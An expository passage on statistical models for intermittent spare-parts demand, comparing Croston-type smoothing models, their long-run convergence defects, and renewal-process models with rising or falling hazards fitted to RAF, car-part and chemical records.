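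The table compares a constant demand probability with one that follows the TSB update. In both cases, the mean forecast is 1.25 units for every future week.

| Event for the example item | Constant θ = 0.25 | θ follows TSB, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in each of the next 4 weeks | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| No demand in the next 4 weeks | 31.6% | 37.9% |
| No demand in the next 52 weeks | 0.00003% | 6.9% |
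| No demand ever again | 0% | 6.8% |

The difference between the two models is modest over four weeks, when the 90 per cent quantile of demand is 10 units in both columns, but large over a year. Each empty week reduces θ by a tenth, which makes the next empty week more likely, and in 6.8 per cent of simulated futures the run of empty weeks never ends. For a typical RAF part, with a demand every nine months and monthly updates, the figure is 32 per cent.

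Many spare parts become dead stock, so a model can reasonably allow some chance that demand stops for good. But in this model that chance depends on β, which forecasters usually choose to make point forecasts accurate, and not on how often parts go out of use. The model also gives the example item a one-in-four chance of eventually selling every week, which is hard to believe of any spare part.

### Counts and order sizes

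The same thing happens to models that smooth whole demand counts, zeros included. Suppose demand in each period has a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and its mean λ follows exponential smoothing. The chance of an empty period is e^(−λ), after which the mean falls to (1 − α)λ. Multiplying the chances of empty periods without end gives

P(no demand ever again) = e^(−λ/α)

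With α = 0.1, this is about 0.005 per cent for an item that sells one unit per period on average, and 37 per cent for one that sells a unit every ten periods. The defect is negligible for items that sell fairly steadily but severe for the slow-moving items that need special methods. Snyder and colleagues warn that series simulated from such models get stuck at zero over moderate to long horizons. Pulling the mean back towards a fixed long-run value prevents this, but the update is then no longer plain exponential smoothing.

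Demand sizes and interdemand times cannot be zero, so Türkmen and colleagues use "shifted" distributions that start at 1. One of their models draws each size from a shifted Poisson distribution, which is one plus a Poisson number, and sets the mean of the total to the smoothed size. They prove that the sizes converge to 1. By the general argument, the sizes must end up repeating some whole number. If that number were 5, the distribution would settle at one plus a Poisson number with mean 4, which gives a 5 only about 20 per cent of the time, so it could not produce a 5 at every demand forever. The shifted Poisson distribution has no spread only when its mean is 1, so 1 is the only possible limit.

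The interdemand times converge to 1 for the same reason, so an item that started with orders for five units about every four weeks ends with orders for exactly one unit every week. Türkmen and colleagues call this slightly more desirable than convergence to zero, but advise against using these models for long lead times.

Taken alone, the sizes converge very slowly. With a mean size of 5 and α = 0.1, more than 1,100 demands pass before half of the simulated series have had their last order above one unit. At one demand every four weeks, that is nearly 90 years.

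Akram and colleagues examined positive values that need not be whole numbers. In their main model the errors are proportional to the level, with α between 0 and 1:

Xᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁(1 + εᵢ)

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁(1 + αεᵢ)

If εᵢ has a mean of zero and never falls below −1, all the model's values stay positive. The level is then its starting value times a long product of independent factors, each with a mean of 1. A theorem by Kakutani shows that such a product converges to zero unless the factors stop varying, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Variation lowers the level over time because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves it 1 per cent below where it started.

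Akram and colleagues simulated three series of 2,000 periods with α = 0.3 and an error standard deviation σ of 0.3, and all three decayed towards zero. The median level falls by a fraction of about α²σ²/2 with each observation. With α = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the median takes about 550 demands to halve. The convergence is therefore mostly a theoretical problem for demand sizes, but it can distort timing forecasts for slow-moving items within a year.

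### What Shenstone and Hyndman ruled out

Shenstone and Hyndman (2003) gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Stochastic models underlying Croston's method for intermittent demand forecasting*, published in a journal in 2005. They explored possible models for Croston's method and three related methods, and concluded that any such model is inconsistent with the properties of intermittent demand. The model would have to be non-stationary, meaning that its behaviour changes over time, and take continuous values, including negative ones.

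The smoothing rule implies that the underlying model must be non-stationary and must allow negative values. Because the errors are uncorrelated, each observation adds α² times the error variance to the variance of the level. The variance of the level therefore keeps growing, which cannot happen in a stationary series. Negative values must be possible because a non-negative series would converge and stop varying.

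Shenstone and Hyndman also tried applying the ARIMA(0,1,1) process to the logarithms of demand sizes and interdemand times, which guarantees positive values. But forecasts from smoothed logarithms differ from Croston's, which smooth the values themselves. For example, the average of orders of 1 and 9 is 5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 3.

They nevertheless found that such flawed models may give useful point forecasts and prediction intervals. Calculations by Akram and colleagues suggest that this is more likely when the horizon is short and α is small. For a series with a level of 100, an error standard deviation of about 32 and α = 0.3, the interval for the next value is 38 to 162 under the normal model and 54 to 186 under a lognormal model, which allows only positive values. Ten periods ahead, the intervals are 17 to 183 and 42 to 236. If α is 0.8, the intervals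 ten periods ahead are −61 to 261 and 15 to 657.

The normal model is therefore a tolerable approximation if the horizon is short, α is small and the values stay well above zero. Demand sizes may meet these conditions, but interdemand times under random timing do not, because their standard deviation is nearly as large as their mean. The poor fit matters for stock levels because demand over a lead time is unusually high when several interdemand times in a row are short, and the normal distribution fits short times worst.

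The impossibility result rules out only models in which non-negative values keep varying forever and the smoothed value is always the mean of the next observation. Croston's forecasts can still be accurate, and it is still possible to attach a distribution to them.

Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder attached a probability model to Croston's method in a 2008 book. In their model, a demand occurs in the next period with probability 1/Q̂, and its size is one plus a Poisson number, with the mean of the total size equal to M̂. Croston's method then updates both estimates. The mean demand for the next period is exactly M̂/Q̂, so Croston's formula does have a model with only whole, positive order sizes, at least for one period ahead. Snyder and colleagues write that Shenstone and Hyndman showed no model leads to Croston's forecasts unless order sizes can be negative, which is too strong a claim for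 one-period forecasts.

The drawback is that the simulated series converge to one unit in every period. Forecasts further ahead also differ from Croston's, because 1/Q̂ rises on average as Q̂ varies, the same effect that causes the inversion bias. For the random item with β = 0.1, this average rises by about 0.7 per cent with each demand, so Croston's constant forecast gradually becomes too low for this model.

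A simpler option is to hold M̂ and Q̂ at their current values while simulating the lead time. The simulated series then do not converge, because the estimates are not updated. However, the resulting distribution treats both estimates as exact and assumes that the demand process will not change during the lead time, even though the reason for smoothing was that it might change.

### Svetunkov and Boylan's reply

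Svetunkov and Boylan (2017), in *Multiplicative State-Space Models for Intermittent Time Series*, argue that the negative conclusion depends on adding the error to the level. They propose a model with multiplicative errors instead. Demand in period t is

Yₜ = oₜ × zₜ

where oₜ is 1 if a demand occurs and 0 otherwise, and zₜ is the potential size, the amount customers would order if they ordered in that period. The potential size follows the same equations as the multiplicative model of Akram and colleagues, and 1 + ε has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal. Rounding zₜ up gives whole units.

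The model has three versions, which differ in how they treat the probability of a demand. In the first, the probability is constant. In the second, based on Croston's method, it is 1 divided by an interval that follows its own multiplicative smoothing model. In the third, based on TSB, the probability is itself random, with a mean that follows exponential smoothing. A forecaster can estimate the smoothing constants by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable, and can also use the likelihood to choose between the versions. The model gives quantiles as well as point forecasts.

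This solves the problem of negative and fractional orders but not the convergence problem, because the martingale argument applies however the errors enter. The argument requires only that values are non-negative and that the smoothed level equals the mean of the next value. Svetunkov and Boylan avoid convergence to zero in their model by dropping the second condition. They usually set the mean of log(1 + ε) to zero, which makes the level the median of the next potential size. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by 13 per cent if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5.

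As a result, the level grows without limit instead of shrinking to zero. If s is the standard deviation of log(1 + ε), the logarithm of the level rises by about α(1 − α)s²/2 per period on average. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the typical order size doubles about every 60 periods, including periods without demand. For weekly data, it doubles about every 14 months, whether or not the sales record supports such growth. A different mean for log(1 + ε) could cancel this growth, but the level would then vary over an ever wider range and no longer be the median of the next order size.

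Svetunkov and Boylan describe a similar outcome for the timing. In the Croston version, the interval between demands either shrinks towards zero, so demand occurs in every period, or grows without limit, so the item becomes obsolete. In the TSB version, one parameter can exceed its permitted range, and they conclude that this version makes sense only for items whose demand is dying out.

The link to Croston's method is also weaker than it seems. The point forecast is a median size multiplied by a median-based probability, which is generally neither the mean nor the median of demand. If an item has demand in a quarter of the weeks, for example, its median weekly demand is zero. Svetunkov and Boylan acknowledge that their forecasts are not means, but consider this a minor issue because stock control needs the whole distribution. That is a reasonable defence of using the model to produce quantiles,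 but not of the claim that it underlies Croston's method, whose forecast is meant to be a mean rate.

The model also implies a different updating rule from Croston's method, which gives every new order the same weight. In the model, potential sizes keep changing during empty periods, when nobody can observe them, so after a long gap the old estimate is less reliable and a new order should get more weight. To reproduce Croston's updates for the interdemand times, Svetunkov and Boylan assume during estimation that the state of the interval does not change between demands, and they concede that this "may be an artificial assumption".

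They distinguish statistical models from "filters", formulas that turn past data into a forecast without explaining how the data arose. They count the 2008 model of Hyndman and co-workers as a filter because it uses exponential smoothing without explaining why demand should behave that way. But that model assigns a probability to every possible demand series, which is all a forecaster needs to calculate quantiles. In this respect it is no worse than the multiplicative model, and both behave badly over long horizons.

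Sandmann and Bober argue that starting with a forecasting technique and then looking for a model to match it reverses the proper order. They began by fitting distributions to the Siemens records. The geometric distribution best fit the interdemand times of all 54 items, and the logarithmic distribution, which allows only whole numbers from 1 upwards, best fit the demand sizes of most items. With constant parameters, such a model has no negative orders and does not converge to a constant. Its forecasts use plain estimates of those parameters instead of Croston's updates.

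## Demand as a renewal process

Sandmann and Bober fit distributions first and then derive forecasts from them. Their approach needs only two distributions, one for the times between demands and one for the demand sizes. If every time and every size is drawn independently from its distribution, the periods with demand form a renewal process. The model assigns a probability to every possible demand series. Its forecast for the next period can also change with the time since the last demand, which Croston's method does not use.

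The term "renewal process" comes from machine maintenance. When a mechanic replaces a failed part with an identical new one, the wait for the next failure starts afresh, regardless of how long earlier parts lasted. Most of renewal theory treats time as continuous, but stock records come in weeks or months, so the version for intermittent demand counts whole periods. Türkmen and colleagues represent each period with a demand as a 1 and every other period as a 0. The sequence is a discrete-time renewal process if the times Qᵢ from each 1 to the next are independent and have the same distribution. The periods need not be independent. For example, an item with a demand exactly every fourth week satisfies the definition, even though a demand this week rules out one next week.

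Croston's own model, with its geometric interdemand times, is a renewal process. Türkmen, Wang and Januschowski (2019) pointed this out in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Deep Renewal Processes* and remarked that researchers had seldom connected intermittent demand with renewal processes, even though both subjects grew out of the supply of spare parts. Syntetos, Babai and Luo (2015) had already studied the errors of Croston's method and SBA under more regular timing in *Forecasting of Compound Erlang Demand*, so the 2019 authors were not quite right to believe that all earlier forecasting studies had used geometric times. Smith and Dekker had also analysed a stock model with renewal demand in 1997. The 2019 paper added a complete probability model for forecasting, with a flexible distribution for the interdemand times.

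### Two distributions fix the probability of every series

Consider again the weekly record 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 1, 0, 0, and suppose that there was also a demand in the week before it began. Because all the draws are independent, the probability of this record is a product over its interdemand times and sizes:

P(Q = 3) P(M = 4) × P(Q = 5) P(M = 7) × P(Q = 1) P(M = 1) × P(Q > 2)

The last factor covers the two empty weeks at the end, which show only that the current interdemand time is longer than two weeks.

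Each possible series has one such product as its probability, and the probabilities of all series of a given length add up to 1. A forecaster calculates every figure from these probabilities. For example, the chance of at least one month without demand is the sum of the probabilities of all series that contain such a month. The forecasts are consistent because they all come from the same probabilities and no series contains a negative or fractional order. For long horizons, there are too many series to list, so the forecaster uses simulation instead of adding up the probabilities.

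Türkmen and colleagues call models of this type, with constant parameters, "static". They compare four, which combine geometric or negative binomial times between demands with Poisson or negative binomial demand sizes. All the distributions are shifted to start at 1. The simplest model has two parameters and the most flexible has four.

### The hazard gives the forecast for the next period

The hazard is the probability that a demand occurs in the k-th period after the last one, given that none has occurred before then:

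h(k) = P(Q = k | Q ≥ k) = P(Q = k) / P(Q ≥ k)

The hazards contain the same information as the distribution itself. For an interdemand time to equal k, demand must fail to occur in the first k − 1 periods and then occur in the next, so

P(Q = k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k − 1)) × h(k)

Now suppose that e empty periods have passed since the last demand. The current interdemand time is then at least e + 1, and the next period has a demand only if it is exactly e + 1. The probability of that is h(e + 1). The size of the demand, if it comes, has mean E[M] whatever the elapsed time, because sizes are independent of times. The mean demand in the next period is therefore

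h(e + 1) × E[M]

The appendix to the 2020 version of the paper by Türkmen and colleagues mistakenly has h(e) in this formula, although the line before it has the correct conditional probability. Code that used the printed formula would produce every forecast one period late, and the forecast just after a demand would be zero, since no interdemand time is shorter than one period.

The formula also settles when a forecast ought to stay the same during empty periods, as the forecasts of Croston's method and SBA do. With independent sizes, it stays the same only if the hazard has one value c for every k. The product above then becomes

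P(Q = k) = (1 − c)^(k−1) × c

which is the geometric distribution. A flat forecast is therefore right for an item with purely random timing and wrong for any other. If the hazard rises, the forecast should rise with each empty period, and if the hazard falls, so should the forecast. TSB always lowers its forecast in empty periods, which suits only a falling hazard.

### Ageing, clustering and near-regular demand

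Syntetos and colleagues list several good reasons to expect a rising hazard for many industrial items. Parts wear, so a part that has run for a long time is more likely to need replacing than a new one. If a few large customers account for most of the demand, another order soon after a big one is unlikely. Customers may also buy in lots. Suppose a workshop uses valves at random moments, 1.25 a week on average, and orders five whenever it has used five. The supplier then gets an order for five about every four weeks, and each interval between orders is the sum of five random waits. The long and short waits partly cancel, so the intervals have a squared coefficient of variation of 0.2, compared with 1 for a single wait.

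If a supplier sees only every r-th event of a Poisson process, the time between the events it sees follows an Erlang distribution. The squared coefficient of variation of these intervals is 1/r, so they are nearly equal when r is large. Syntetos and colleagues therefore treat r as a measure of how deterministic the demand is.

The static models of Türkmen and colleagues use a counterpart in whole periods, the shifted negative binomial distribution:

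P(Q = k) = C(k + r − 2, k − 1) × (1 − π)^r × π^(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here r is a positive shape parameter, which need not be a whole number, π lies between 0 and 1, and C is the binomial coefficient. The mean is μ = 1 + rπ/(1 − π) and the variance is (μ − 1)/(1 − π).

The role of r is easiest to see from the ratio of one probability to the one before it, which is

P(Q = k + 1) / P(Q = k) = π × (1 + (r − 1)/k)

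If r = 1, the ratio is always π and the distribution is geometric. If r is above 1, the early ratios are larger than the later ones, which moves probability away from the shortest times and makes the hazard rise with k. This is called ageing, by analogy with a part that wears out. If r is below 1, the hazard falls with k, and demands come in clusters separated by long gaps. In every case the hazard approaches 1 − π as k increases.

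For the example item, with its mean interdemand time of four weeks, a shape of r = 3 gives π = 1/2. The formula then reduces to k(k + 1)/2^(k+3), so the first three probabilities are 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875. The hazard is 0.125 in the first week after a demand, 0.1875/0.875 = 0.214 in the second and 0.1875/0.6875 = 0.273 in the third. The table compares these hazards with those for other shapes with the same mean.

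| Empty weeks so far | r = 0.5 | r = 1 (geometric) | r = 3 | Limit of very large r | Exactly regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.157 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.388 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.250 | 0.341 | 0.476 | cannot occur |
| Variance of Q | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Multiplying a hazard by the order size of five gives the forecast for the next week. With r = 3, the forecast is 0.63 just after a demand and rises to 1.70 after four weeks without demand, while the correct forecast under random timing is always 1.25. Croston's method would therefore forecast twice the true mean in the week after a demand, which is when a firm that reorders after each sale uses the forecast.

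The time since the last demand also changes the probability of a longer gap. With r = 3, the chance of no demand in the next four weeks is 34 per cent just after a demand and 16 per cent after four weeks without one. Under random timing it is 32 per cent in both cases.

With r = 0.5 the forecast moves the other way, from 1.89 just after a demand to 0.99 after four empty weeks. But a falling hazard does not prove that one demand triggers another. Suppose an item has a 50 per cent chance of a demand each week in busy seasons and 10 per cent in quiet ones. The hazard is constant within each season, but a long gap is more likely in a quiet season, so over the whole record the hazard falls as the time since the last demand grows.

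Türkmen and colleagues also use the negative binomial for nearly periodic demand, where interdemand times are concentrated around a fixed value. The hazard is then close to zero at first and rises steeply as the usual time approaches. The negative binomial hazard can only rise, fall or stay constant, but some regular items have a hazard that goes up and down. If a customer orders every fourth week but sometimes skips an order, the hazard has peaks at 4, 8 and 12 weeks and is zero in between.

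### Croston's ratio estimates the long-run rate

Over a long period, N demands take about N × E[Q] periods and bring in about N × E[M] units, so average demand per period approaches

E[M] / E[Q]

Long-run average demand per week equals the mean order size divided by the mean interval between orders. This holds for any renewal process in which both means are finite, whatever the shape of the hazard, and even if an order's size depends on the wait before it. Croston's M̂/Q̂ estimates this ratio. Aside from the inversion bias, Croston's method therefore estimates the right average for regular, random and clustered items, but it wrongly uses that average as the forecast for every week.

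The renewal model's forecasts change from week to week, but their mean equals this average. In the long run, the share of weeks that begin after exactly e empty weeks is P(Q > e)/E[Q]. *Dancing to the Rhythm of Demand* (Van der Auweraer, Van Pelt and Arts, 2026) also uses this result. Weighting each forecast h(e + 1) × E[M] by its share of weeks and summing gives exactly E[M]/E[Q]. For the item with r = 3, the weighted average of all the forecasts, including low ones such as 0.63 and high ones such as 1.70, is 1.25.

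The elapsed time also matters less for weeks further ahead. Just after a demand, the mean forecasts for the next five weeks with r = 3 are 0.63, 1.02, 1.18, 1.24 and 1.25, the last of which equals the long-run rate to two decimal places. The effect of elapsed time lasts longer for items with more regular timing, and it never fades if the timing is exactly regular.

### Fitting the model to a record

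Türkmen and colleagues fit their models by maximum likelihood. The probability of a record is a product of separate factors for sizes and times, so a forecaster can fit the two distributions separately. The size distribution is easy to fit because the record contains each size in full. For shifted Poisson sizes, the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is the average observed size.

The times need more care, because the last one is unfinished. Leaving it out makes the estimated times too short. In the 11-week record, let θ be a constant probability of demand. The factors for the times multiply to

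θ³ × (1 − θ)⁸

In an 11-week record with three demands totaling 12 units and two empty weeks at the end, the likelihood is θ³ × (1 − θ)⁸, where θ is the probability of demand in a given week. This is largest at θ = 3/11, which gives an average interdemand time of 3.67 weeks. Without the two empty weeks at the end, the likelihood is θ³ × (1 − θ)⁶, which is largest at θ = 1/3 and gives an average of 3 weeks. Since the average demand size is 4 units, the estimated demand rate is 1.33 units per week without the empty weeks and 1.09 with them, which equals the 12 units divided by the 11 weeks of the record.

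The difference grows if demand stops. After ten more empty weeks, the estimated average time between demands is 7 weeks if the unfinished interval is included and still 3 weeks if it is not. A fitted renewal model's estimate of the demand rate therefore falls when an item goes out of use, but only gradually, because the model weights old and new weeks equally.

The beginning of the record has a similar problem, because most records start partway through an interval. Van der Auweraer and colleagues treat the first interval like the last one, as known only to be at least as long as the part in the record. If the first demand comes in period t, their factor is P(Q ≥ t). For a process that has been running for a long time, the exact probability is P(Q ≥ t)/E[Q]. Leaving out the divisor makes their estimated times somewhat too long. If nothing is known about the weeks before the 11-week record,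 their method with geometric times gives an average of 5 weeks, and the exact formula gives 3.67. A forecaster can avoid the issue by starting the calculation just after the first demand, which loses some information. The average is then 4 weeks.

Türkmen and colleagues number the periods as if a demand had occurred just before the record began, so the first wait counts as a complete interval. This does no harm when demands occur at random, because the wait from an arbitrary week then has the same distribution as the wait from a demand. But if an item has a demand exactly every fourth week, the first wait averages only 2.5 weeks.

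The procedure is easiest to follow on a real item. Van der Auweraer and colleagues worked with a maker of speciality chemicals whose products each have one or a few customers. In 53 periods, one product had demands of 3 to 6 units, with complete interdemand times of 6, 6, 8, 10, 9 and 11 periods. To these times they fitted the discrete Weibull distribution, for which

P(Q ≥ k) = q^((k−1)^β)

with q between 0 and 1. The hazard rises if the shape β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, and β = 1 gives the geometric distribution. The estimated shape was 4.87. The resulting hazard is almost zero in the first period after a demand, about 2 per cent in the fourth, 18 per cent in the seventh and 57 per cent in the tenth. The standard error of the shape was 1.64, so even six intervals were enough to reject a constant or falling hazard, with a p-value of 0.009. Few products are this regular, however.

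### How common rising hazards are

Van der Auweraer and colleagues repeated the exercise on the company's whole product range and on four public data sets, fitting the discrete Weibull distribution to the first half of each series. From the public data sets, they kept only series with at least four demands in the first half and at least three in the second.

| Data set | Series | Estimated shape above 1 | Significantly above 1, 5 per cent level |
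|---|---|---|---|
| Speciality chemicals | 865 | 58% | 23% |
| RAF parts | 2,641 | 64% | 6% |
| Car parts, 51 months | 1,142 | 45% | 3% |
| Car parts, 24 months | 3,000 | 64% | 24% |
| Walmart daily sales | 30,490 | 12% | 1% |

If every item had a constant hazard, roughly 5 per cent of the series would still pass the test. By that standard, only the chemicals and the 24-month car parts show clear signs of regular timing. The result for those car parts is of little use, because their interdemand times average 1.3 months, and an item with demand in nearly every month is trivially regular.

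The figures for the RAF parts and the 51-month car parts are less conclusive than they look, because each series has only a handful of intervals. With so few, the test would miss most items whose hazard does rise. Maximum likelihood also tends to overestimate the Weibull shape in small samples, so the 64 per cent of RAF parts with an estimate above 1 is weak evidence of ageing.

For the Walmart items, the estimated hazard usually falls. Van der Auweraer and colleagues deleted every stretch of 30 or more days without sales, to avoid treating missing products as long gaps. This removes the longest intervals, so it should have made rising hazards more common. Falling hazards are plausible in shops, where many customers buy independently and promotions or seasons change the demand rate for weeks at a time. If these changes are the cause, a static model with a falling hazard describes the average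 pattern without explaining it.

The choice of distribution also matters. Among the 296 chemicals that Van der Auweraer and colleagues kept for their stock tests because the timing looked regular, the discrete Weibull had the highest likelihood for the times between demands of 243. A shifted mixture of binomial distributions, which suits very regular times, was best for 47, and the shifted negative binomial for only 6. The comparison favours the Weibull somewhat, because most of these items were selected by a test based on it. The negative binomial did better for demand sizes, where it was the best choice for 113 of the 296 chemicals and for 271 of the 412 RAF parts kept on similar grounds.

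The best-fitting of several candidate distributions can still fit poorly. A simulation-based test at the 5 per cent level rejected the chosen distribution of times between demands for 8 of the 296 chemicals, fewer than the 15 or so expected by chance. It rejected the chosen distribution of demand sizes for 59, about four times the number expected by chance. Smooth distributions may fit the sizes badly because customers' order quantities often cluster on a few values, such as full pallets.

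### The negative binomial cannot be exactly regular

The variance of the shifted negative binomial is (μ − 1)/(1 − π). Because 1 − π is at most 1, the variance is never below μ − 1. As r grows, the distribution approaches a shifted Poisson with variance μ − 1. The variance of the Erlang distribution has no such lower bound.

For the example item, which has a mean interval of 4 weeks, the negative binomial allows a standard deviation no lower than 1.73 weeks. If demand in fact occurs exactly every fourth week, the best-fitting negative binomial still gives a 5 per cent chance of demand in the week after the last one. After three empty weeks, it gives only a 39 per cent chance of demand in the fourth, when demand is certain. The bound is less restrictive for long intervals. An item with a demand once a year on average can have a standard deviation as low as 7 weeks, or 14 per cent of the mean.

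The chemical product with intervals between 6 and 11 periods is too regular for the negative binomial. Its complete times average 8.3 with a variance of about 4, well below the distribution's minimum of 7.3 for that mean. When Van der Auweraer and colleagues fitted the negative binomial, its likelihood was the same as the Poisson's because the best fit was at the limit where the two distributions coincide. The observed times were about twice as probable under the discrete Weibull. Because the Weibull can approach exact regularity, its estimated shape can grow without limit for intervals such as 10, 10 and 11. In such cases, Van der Auweraer and colleagues used the mixture of binomials instead.

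### Too few intervals to learn the timing

The shape of a flexible hazard has to be estimated from each item's own intervals, and slow-moving items have few. Türkmen and colleagues report an average of 8.5 demands per RAF part in 84 months and 12.8 per car part in 51 months.

Eight or so intervals provide little evidence about the distribution of times between demands. Suppose the example item's true times follow the negative binomial with r = 3 and a mean of 4 weeks. Each observed interval then raises the log-likelihood of the true distribution, relative to a geometric with the same mean, by about 0.09 on average. After eight intervals, the data are typically only about twice as probable under the true distribution as under the geometric. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 33 intervals, or more than two and a half years of weekly data. For a part with a demand every nine months, 33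 intervals would take about 25 years.

With so few intervals, randomly timed demand can easily look regular by chance. The fitted model then forecasts too little just after a demand and too much later. Van der Auweraer and colleagues warn of overfitting and suspect that their own estimates exaggerated how regular demand was for some chemicals. The geometric distribution is therefore a sensible starting point for most individual slow-moving items, and a forecaster should have either a long record or some knowledge of the customers before replacing it.

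### When sizes and times depend on each other

The forecast h(e + 1) × E[M] assumes that the next order has the same expected size after a long gap as after a short one. If a customer uses an item steadily and reorders what was used, longer gaps will bring larger orders. Pennings, van Dalen and van der Laan (2017), in *Exploiting elapsed time for managing intermittent demand for spare parts*, argue that maintenance work and the pooling of requests into larger orders can each produce this pattern.

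The correct forecast in that case is h(e + 1) multiplied by the mean size after a gap of e + 1 periods. Suppose the example item has random timing, but customers order 1.25 units on average for each week since the last order. The hazard is constant, the mean size is still 5 and the long-run rate is still 1.25, but the forecast should rise from 0.31 just after a demand to 1.56 after four empty weeks.

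Van der Auweraer and colleagues found a correlation between order sizes and the intervals between orders that was significant at the 5 per cent level for 50 of the 865 chemicals, or 5.8 per cent. Since chance would produce nearly as many, they kept the assumption of independence. But the test is weak for individual items. The product with intervals of 6 to 11 periods had a correlation of 0.63, which was not significant with only six pairs of values. Of the 50 significant correlations, 36 were positive, so larger orders may well follow longer gaps for some products, although skewed data can produce a similar imbalance.

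Türkmen and colleagues raise the possibility of dependence in the other direction, where a customer who stocks up with a large order waits longer before ordering again. A model for this would let the next interdemand time depend on the size of the last order.

Successive interdemand times may also depend on each other, even if every customer orders at regular intervals. Suppose two workshops each order every eight weeks, and the second always orders one week after the first. The supplier sees interdemand times of 1, 7, 1, 7 and so on, with a mean of 4. A renewal model fitted to these times gives 1 and 7 equal probability after every demand, although the supplier could predict the next time exactly from the last one. In general, the combined orders of several independent customers form a renewal process only if each customer orders at random. Van der Auweraer and colleagues suggest tracking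 the time since each customer's last order separately, which requires records that identify the customer.

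## Letting interdemand times and sizes change over time

A static renewal model weights old and new interdemand times equally, so it adapts slowly when demand changes. Spare parts in particular tend to have a life cycle. Snyder and colleagues describe demand that rises as machines age, then falls as the machines fail completely or go out of service. Suppose an item's mean interdemand time was four weeks in the first year and eight weeks in the second. A static model fitted to both years estimates the mean at 5.3 weeks. A smoothed average with α = 0.1 reaches only about 6.0 weeks, because just six or seven demands have occurred at the new rate, but it will approach eight weeks sooner than the static estimate.

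Besides drift, a static model leaves out the correlation that Willemain and co-workers found between successive interdemand times, and any tendency of customers to wait longer after a large order.

Snyder and colleagues fitted nine models, some with constant parameters and some with changing ones, to 45 months of demand for 1,046 car parts. They chose a model for each part using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. By this criterion, constant parameters were best for 60 per cent of the parts, and by a stricter one, for 77 per cent. But the sample included only parts with some demand in both the first and the last 15 months, which excluded many that were being introduced or phased out. The share of changing items in a whole catalogue is probably higher, though the records for the slowest parts are too short to show any change.

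### What a conditional renewal model gives up

Türkmen and colleagues handle change with what they call a self-modulating renewal process. Its interdemand times follow a conditional distribution

P(Qᵢ = k | Hᵢ₋₁)

where Hᵢ₋₁ is the history up to the previous demand, including all earlier interdemand times and sizes. The rule that turns a history into a distribution is the same for every i.

Letting interdemand times and sizes change over time means dropping the assumption that interdemand times are independent. A new wait still starts at each demand, but its distribution now depends on what came before. The probability of a record is still a product with one factor per interval and one per size, and the chance of a demand in the next period is still the hazard h(e + 1), calculated from the current distribution.

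Taken literally, the definition excludes almost nothing, because the history includes the number of demands so far and the "same rule" could give a different distribution after every demand. What a model assumes therefore depends on the choice of rule. Forecasters have mainly used smoothing, damped smoothing and neural networks.

### Smoothed models

The simplest rule takes Croston's two averages and makes them the means of the next distributions:

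Qᵢ₊₁ ~ shifted geometric with mean Q̂ᵢ, where Q̂ᵢ = (1 − α)Q̂ᵢ₋₁ + αQᵢ

Mᵢ₊₁ ~ shifted Poisson with mean M̂ᵢ, where M̂ᵢ = (1 − α)M̂ᵢ₋₁ + αMᵢ

This is the 2008 model of Hyndman and co-workers, which Snyder and colleagues call the modified Croston model. It uses the same α for both averages, and its forecast for the next period does not change between demands.

A probability model also allows α to be chosen by maximum likelihood. Suppose the example item, with Q̂ = 4 and M̂ = 5, receives an order for nine units after two weeks. Under the model, that interval had a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188 and that size a probability of 0.030, so the order contributes a factor of 0.0056 to the likelihood. With α = 0.1, the means then move to 3.8 and 5.4, which determine the factor for the next order. A different α would produce different means and therefore a different product of factors over the whole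 record. The maximum likelihood estimates are the α and starting values that give the largest product. If the estimated α is close to zero, the means barely move from their starting values, which indicates that the item hardly needs smoothing.

Türkmen and colleagues fix α at 0.1 instead. They also replace the geometric distribution with the shifted negative binomial, which lets the forecast rise or fall as empty periods pass. In their version the mean moves with each demand while the ratio ν = Var(Q)/(Q̂ − 1) stays constant. This has a side effect, because the shape parameter is

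r = (Q̂ − 1)/(ν − 1)

and so changes along with the mean. With ν = 2, an item with a smoothed interval of four weeks has r = 3 and a rising hazard. If the smoothed interval falls to two weeks, r becomes 1 and the timing is purely random. Below two weeks, the same model treats the item's demands as clustered. Nothing in the data need support this switch, which comes from the way the model is parameterized.

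Changing the distribution does not stop the simulated series from converging to one unit in every period, either.

### Damped models

Damping adds a pull towards a long-run level Q̄:

Q̂ᵢ = (1 − φ − α)Q̄ + φQ̂ᵢ₋₁ + αQᵢ, with φ + α < 1

If φ + α equalled 1, the first term would vanish, leaving ordinary smoothing. With α = 0, the level returns to Q̄ and stays there, as in a static model.

Without damping, the expected next level is always the current one, which is why the simulated series stop varying. With damping, it is

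Q̄ + (φ + α)(Q̂ᵢ₋₁ − Q̄)

so on average each demand removes a fixed share of the gap between the level and Q̄. For Q̄ = 4, φ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, that share is a tenth, and the expected gap halves in between six and seven demands, or about half a year for the example item. Even an endless run of one-week intervals could push the level no lower than 2.5, where the pull towards 4 balances it. The geometric distribution therefore always keeps some spread, and the simulated intervals go on varying. In the long run the level has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.82.

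Snyder and colleagues apply damping period by period instead of demand by demand. In their version the probability p of a demand in period t follows

pₜ = (1 − φ − α)p̄ + φpₜ₋₁ + αxₜ₋₁

where xₜ₋₁ is 1 if the previous period had a demand and 0 otherwise, and p̄ is the long-run probability. This is the TSB update with a pull added. A second recursion with the same φ and α tracks mean demand per period, and the ratio of the two gives the mean order size. Sharing the constants saves parameters, and it also keeps that ratio from falling below one unit, provided that it starts at one or more and its long-run value is at least one.

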